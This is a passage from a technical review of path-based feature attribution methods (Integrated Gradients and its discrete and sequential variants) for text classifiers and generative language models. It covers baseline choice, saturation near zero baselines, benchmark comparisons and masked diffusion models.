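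The sufficiency results have a further problem if the experiments used the code printed in the thesis, which keeps only the tokens with the largest scores. The IG baseline leaves the start marker unchanged, so the marker has a score of zero and the test normally deletes it. But RoBERTa's classifier predicts from the marker's position. After the deletion, it would use whichever word comes first, which it was never trained to do. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem because it deletes the tokens with the largest scores and leaves the start marker in place.

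The two studies also found different best baselines for IG. In Enguehard's tests of RoBERTa on SST2, switching from [PAD] to [MASK] improved IG's comprehensiveness from 0.227 to 0.405. On BERTAgent, which builds on the same architecture, [MASK] was slightly but consistently worse than [PAD]. The difference between the two RoBERTa runs on SST2 can't explain this, because IG also improved greatly with [MASK] on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The benefit of [MASK] may depend on the task or on how the model was fine-tuned, but neither study varied these factors separately.

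Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros as the baseline mainly because BERTAgent's output for them was closest to zero at almost every length. An output of zero is also neutral for this model, since positive values stand for high agency and negative values for low agency. Zero is not neutral for a sentiment classifier that outputs probabilities.

They then asked three psychologists to judge IG's explanations of 200 texts. They excluded 22 texts because at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent had the sign of the agency wrong. In the rest, IG had usually marked most of the relevant passages, though false alarms occurred in about 20% of the texts. The psychologists did not always agree, and they saw edited highlights instead of raw IG scores. The editing combined "not" with the word it negates and hid scores whose sign conflicted with the overall prediction. The evaluation did not include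 SIG, so we can't tell from it which method people would prefer.

### Tests with a known answer

To keep the similarity between SIG and erasure from affecting the results, a researcher could test the methods on a model whose decisive words are known in advance. This would mean training a classifier on texts in which one planted word always determines the label, confirming that the classifier follows this rule, and checking whether each method ranks that word first. None of the four studies (Sanyal and Ren; Enguehard; Sinha Roy and Kundu; Aghababaei and colleagues) tests its methods this way, because they all rely on erasure scores, human judgement or both.

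A test with one planted word would probably be too easy, because IG and SIG should both find it. A test with two would be more informative, because SIG and IG give different scores both when either word is enough to determine the label and when the label requires both words. The researcher would have to decide beforehand whether a correct score means a word's share of the output or the effect of removing only that word.

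A test of DIG should plant an ordinary word, such as "table". DIG's path would then pass near real words that are similar in meaning, perhaps "desk" and "chair", but irrelevant to the classifier's prediction. If DIG still identified "table" more reliably than IG from the same baseline, this would be better evidence for using a path through real words than a higher erasure score would be.

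## Interpolation in models that generate text

Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, are harder to explain with path methods than sentiment classifiers are. Their inputs are often much longer, many have no [MASK] token, and they make a new prediction for every token they generate. Nobody seems to have published a test of DIG or SIG on such a model. The closest evidence, from plain IG, suggests that a straight-line path from zero vectors can distort the scores, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the test.

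### Choosing an output and a baseline

An autoregressive model generates text from left to right. At each step it takes the prompt and the text generated so far, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To explain one generated token, a researcher can use its logit or log-probability as $F$ without changing the formulas of IG, DIG and SIG. For the prompt "The capital of France is", $F$ might be the logit of "Paris".

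The Inseq library offers IG, DIG and SIG for generative models and repeats the attribution for each output token. This makes it easy to run DIG or SIG on GPT-2, but there is no evidence yet that their scores are better than IG's.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend a zero vector or [PAD] for GPT models, but GPT-2 has no padding token. Its only special token marks the end of a text, so it signals that a new text is about to begin, not that a word is missing. *Jacobian Scopes* faced a similar choice when replacing tokens in its tests. It avoided start and end markers because models tend to direct a lot of attention to them regardless of the text. This wasn't fully possible for Qwen, a family of models whose padding token is also its end marker.

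A second prompt can also serve as the baseline. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts in this way to study the internal components of language models. Applied to words, the baseline for "The capital of France is" could be "The capital of Italy is", which is also ordinary text. If "France" and "Italy" are single tokens, "France" gets the whole change in the output on any path, because no other word changes. But the score then explains only why the model prefers "Paris" more after "France" than after "Italy", and the word "capital" scores zero although the answer depends on it.

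### What SIG costs on a long prompt

With 50 steps per token, SIG needs 50,000 gradient evaluations to explain one output of a 1,000-token prompt, while IG needs 50. For a short translation prompt on an Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card, *Jacobian Scopes* measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass. At that speed, 50,000 evaluations would take 80 minutes. They would take longer on a 1,000-token prompt because each pass is slower.

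Leave-one-out masking gives SIG's exact word scores in 1,001 forward passes, which take a little over a minute at the same speed. Its advantage over SIG grows with the length of the answer. One forward pass over the prompt and a finished answer returns the probability of every token in the answer, so the same 1,001 passes also explain an answer of 200 tokens. SIG needs a separate backward pass for each of the 200 tokens at every interpolation point, for a total of ten million backward passes.

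### Near a zero baseline

The most direct evidence that off-manifold points cause problems in a generative model is a case study in *Jacobian Scopes*, in which Llama-3.2 1B completes a prompt by predicting that a person is "liberal". The gradient at the real input identifies "Columbia" as the most influential word. IG, with a zero-vector baseline and 20 interpolation points, obscures "Columbia" by giving very high scores to tokens at the start of the prompt.

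The paper then plots the gradients at several points on the line. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, where the input is almost entirely zero, the gradients are large on the first few tokens and fall roughly exponentially with token position. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. The gradients resemble those that point to "Columbia" only near the real input.

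Part of this behaviour probably comes from the way Llama processes its input. Before the first layer computes anything, the model rescales each token's vector $u$ to a standard size. Leaving out a set of learned weights, the formula is

$$N(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(u_j^2) + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the numbers in the embedding $x$, which measures their typical size. At position $\alpha$ on the line from zero, the rescaled vector has a typical size of $\alpha r / \sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}$. Suppose that $r$ is ten times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

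| Position on the line ($\alpha$) | Size after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.995 |

The first layer receives 71% of the full signal a tenth of the way along the line, and very little changes in the second half. This is the saturation problem described at the beginning, except that the function now levels off soon after the baseline. A sum over 20 evenly spaced points would estimate the total rise as 0.75 instead of 0.995.

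Large gradients near zero are therefore not just noise, because some of the change in the model's output from an empty input to a full sentence happens there. IG must count that change to satisfy completeness. The problem is how IG divides it among the words, since the model's response to an almost empty input may be a poor guide to how it uses "Columbia" in the real sentence.

The case study also uses an unusual token score, the Euclidean length of a token's attributions, whereas DIG and SIG use their sum. For attributions of 3 and −3, the length is about 4.2 and the sum is 0. Large gradients with mixed signs raise the length much more than the sum, so the early tokens might dominate less if the scores were sums.

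The finding applies less directly to a baseline made of real tokens, because the line between two embeddings usually stays well away from zero. For example, the midpoint of two equally long vectors at right angles has 71% of their length. A sentence whose word embeddings are all halfway to the padding token's is still strange input, but not because they are close to zero.

A zero baseline could cause more problems for DIG than for IG, because DIG's sum multiplies the gradient at the baseline by the path's last step, which is often long. The 20-point version of IG starts at $\alpha = 0.05$ and never computes that gradient. SIG avoids the all-zero sentence because it sets only one token to zero at a time.

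### A benchmark on six models

*Jacobian Scopes* also compares attribution methods on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage. In the other, it predicts the last word of an English translation after reading the German original. The test replaces the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that a method scores highest, then combines the resulting drops in the correct word's log-probability into one score. A more negative score is better.

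The most informative comparison is between IG and gradient-times-input. With a zero baseline, both multiply the embedding by a gradient and take the length of the result. IG averages the gradient over 20 points, while gradient-times-input uses only the last of them, so comparing the two shows the effect of including the other 19. Each cell below lists IG first. The test replaced tokens with zero vectors in the first two columns of scores and with padding tokens in the last two.

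| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | Translation, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 / −1.28 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.36 / −1.61 | −1.27 / −1.46 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 / −1.12 | −0.61 / −0.77 | −0.77 / −1.32 | −0.70 / −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 / −1.72 | −1.36 / −1.35 | −2.06 / −2.06 | −2.08 / −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.39 | −1.12 / −1.11 | −1.80 / −1.81 | −1.80 / −1.80 |
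| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 / −1.56 | −0.87 / −1.36 | −0.81 / −0.80 | −1.02 / −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 / −1.70 | −1.34 / −1.17 | −0.51 / −0.51 | −0.42 / −0.43 |

On Llama, averaging gradients along the line made the scores worse in seven of eight comparisons and no better in the eighth. IG scored worse there even when the test replaced tokens with zeros, which matches its baseline. On Qwen, the two methods had nearly the same scores in every comparison, so the 19 additional gradients made almost no difference.

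The results for Gemma depend on the replacement token. With zeros, IG was far behind on the smaller model but clearly ahead on the larger one for translation. With padding, all these differences disappeared. The padding test may be too weak to separate the methods on Gemma. For translation on the smaller model, even a random ranking of tokens scored −0.85, compared with −1.02 for IG.

The paper says that attention sinks probably contributed to IG's worse results, but the benchmark doesn't show that they did. The paper's clearest example of the distortion is at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, which the benchmark's 20 steps skip. A direct test would leave out the first few interpolation points, or start from a padding token, and check whether IG then does as well as the other methods on Llama. The benchmark also leaves out DIG and SIG, although the paper mentions DIG as an adaptation of IG to language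 models.

### Weighting the line differently

If the points near the baseline distort the scores, a method could give them less weight. Arora and colleagues derive such a weighting for their method, which ranks internal components such as attention heads. In each training step, the method draws a random number $k$ and keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components at their values for the original prompt. It shifts the others towards their values for the second prompt, then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original prediction.

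They prove that one step of plain gradient descent produces, on average, a version of IG in which the position $t$ between the two prompts has the weight

$$\rho(t) = 6t(1-t).$$

The scores match this weighted IG up to a shift, a constant factor and a small error. Ordinary IG gives the first tenth of the line 10% of the total weight, while the weighted version gives it 2.8% and puts more weight on the middle. If the method draws small values of $k$ more often, the weight becomes $2(1-t)$ and the first tenth gets 19%.

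Weights of this kind generally break completeness, since the weighted sum no longer equals the change in the output. The method's success also isn't evidence that these weights improve IG, because the method trains for 500 to 5,000 steps and the result applies only to the first step.

The paper also compares two ways of computing IG for internal components, which are relevant to the choice of path. Even when the input moves in a straight line, a component inside the network usually follows a path that isn't straight. One formula doesn't account for this and multiplies the component's total change by its average gradient. The other, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change in that step.

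Suppose a component rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 4 respectively. The first formula gives $1 \times 3 = 3$, while conductance gives $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.2$. If the component had risen evenly, both would give 3.

Arora and colleagues found that the two formulas strongly agree on MIB, a benchmark for finding the components behind a prediction. They suggest that components change by similar amounts in each step, so uneven steps seem to matter little on this benchmark. Both formulas use gradients from the same points, so their agreement doesn't show whether those points are off-manifold. DIG changes the points as well as the steps.

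They also test the equivalent of leave-one-out masking, replacing one component at a time with its value for the second prompt. This was among the stronger methods, and it ranked components similarly to their own method.

### Models trained on partly masked text

Masked diffusion language models generate text by starting from a sequence of [MASK] tokens and replacing them with words over a series of steps. In training, the model learns to restore the missing tokens in texts where each token has been masked with probability $t$. Since $t$ varies from 0 to 1, training covers everything from intact texts to completely masked ones.

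This makes [MASK] a much better baseline than in BERT. If training draws $t$ uniformly, every number of masked tokens from 0 to $n$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$, in a text of $n$ tokens. With 25 tokens, about 4% of the training examples have exactly one mask, and another 4% are fully masked. BERT's original training selects only about 15% of the tokens, so it almost never produces the fully masked sentence that IG starts from.

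Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this argument for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model they trained on more than a trillion tokens. They say the model learns that [MASK] means there is no information at that position, so replacing a word with [MASK] gives it a kind of input it saw in training. Fine-tuning could weaken this advantage if it masks only the answers, because the model then gets no further training on masked prompts.

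Training on masked text covers the two ends of IG's path but not the points between them, because every position in a training text contains either a word or [MASK], never a blend of the two. As in the earlier example with a hidden term, a function can be correct for every combination of words and masks and still get misleading IG scores. Even perfect training on masked text wouldn't rule out such a function, but it would support leave-one-out scores, which use only complete tokens and masks.

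In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) apply IG to DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model adapted from GPT-2. At a chosen generation step, they record one layer's activations with the real prompt and again with the whole prompt masked, keeping the tokens generated so far in place both times. They then move in a straight line from the masked-prompt activations to the real-prompt activations, using 12 interpolation steps, and measure how each position contributes to the log-probability of the answer.

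This design is a compromise between IG and SIG, because the prompt tokens move together while the generated text stays intact. The scores belong to positions in a layer rather than strictly to words, because above the input, the activation at one position already contains information from others. The activations at the generated positions also change when the prompt is removed, so part of the total score can go to them rather than the prompt.

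Aswal and Hudelot use the method to test hypotheses about the model. In one task, the model had to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it answered "yes" too often. They tested whether the model draws on the prompt at different layers for "yes" and "no" answers, but the attributions centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both. In another task, the model had to follow a chain of facts to the right answer. When it succeeded, the facts on the correct chain received a larger share of the positive scores than expected by chance.

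These results are plausible, but they don't test the path. Twelve steps kept the completeness error within tolerance, which shows only that the numerical approximation is adequate. The straight line is also justified as the only path that preserves symmetry, but counterexamples by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn and by Lerma and Lucas contradict this claim. A better check would compare the scores with ones computed entirely from partly masked prompts, which the model was trained on.

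### Paths through observed examples

DIG chooses a real value for each position separately, so together the values can still form a combination that never occurs. Niwarthana and colleagues address this problem in genetics by routing the path through complete genotypes from the training data.

Their method first links each person in the training data to the five whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants. It then finds the shortest chain of people from a healthy control to the patient whose prediction it is explaining. The path moves in straight lines from each person's embedding to the next, and the method averages the scores over several such paths. The points between two people are still blends, but of two similar genotypes instead of a patient and a distant baseline.

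To test the scores on the Parkinson's disease model, they removed the top-ranked variants and measured how much of the prediction remained, with less remaining being better. They ran the test in two ways because they expected each to favour a different kind of method. One replaces variants individually, and the other moves the altered genotype to the nearest genotype that a real person carries.

| Method | Individual replacement | Nearest real genotype |
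|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| DIG | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| One variant changed at a time | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Path through real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The path through real genotypes did best in both tests, but changing one variant at a time came close. That method is the equivalent of leave-one-out masking, and therefore of SIG's exact scores. In the simulation with interacting variants, it also beat DIG, by 0.48 to 0.44, but scored well below the path through real genotypes. That path may therefore have a larger advantage when features interact strongly.

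The method needs real people who lie between the control and the patient, and these may be rare. On average, a person differs from the control at 612 of 1,654 variants and from their nearest neighbour at 198. A person can be a step on the path only if they match both endpoints at all 1,042 variants where the two agree. If the 198 differences were spread evenly, about 125 would fall on those variants and disqualify even the nearest neighbour. When no chain of such people exists, the method uses the straight line instead.

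Text would make this problem much worse. A variant has three possible values, while each position in a sentence can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Two unrelated reviews differ at almost every position, so the nearest review in the training data is usually not much closer to a given review than a baseline of [MASK] tokens. Adding or removing a word also shifts all the words after it.

For a masked diffusion model, partially masked versions of the sentence can serve as the intermediate examples. Starting from a fully masked prompt, a researcher could restore one token at a time and credit each token with the change in output that it causes. These credits add up to the total change in output, and every intermediate input is of a kind used in training. Averaging over many random orders estimates the Shapley–Shubik scores. For a 1,000-token prompt, each order takes about 1,000 forward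 passes, roughly as many as leave-one-out masking. Fifty orders would need no more forward passes than SIG needs gradient evaluations.
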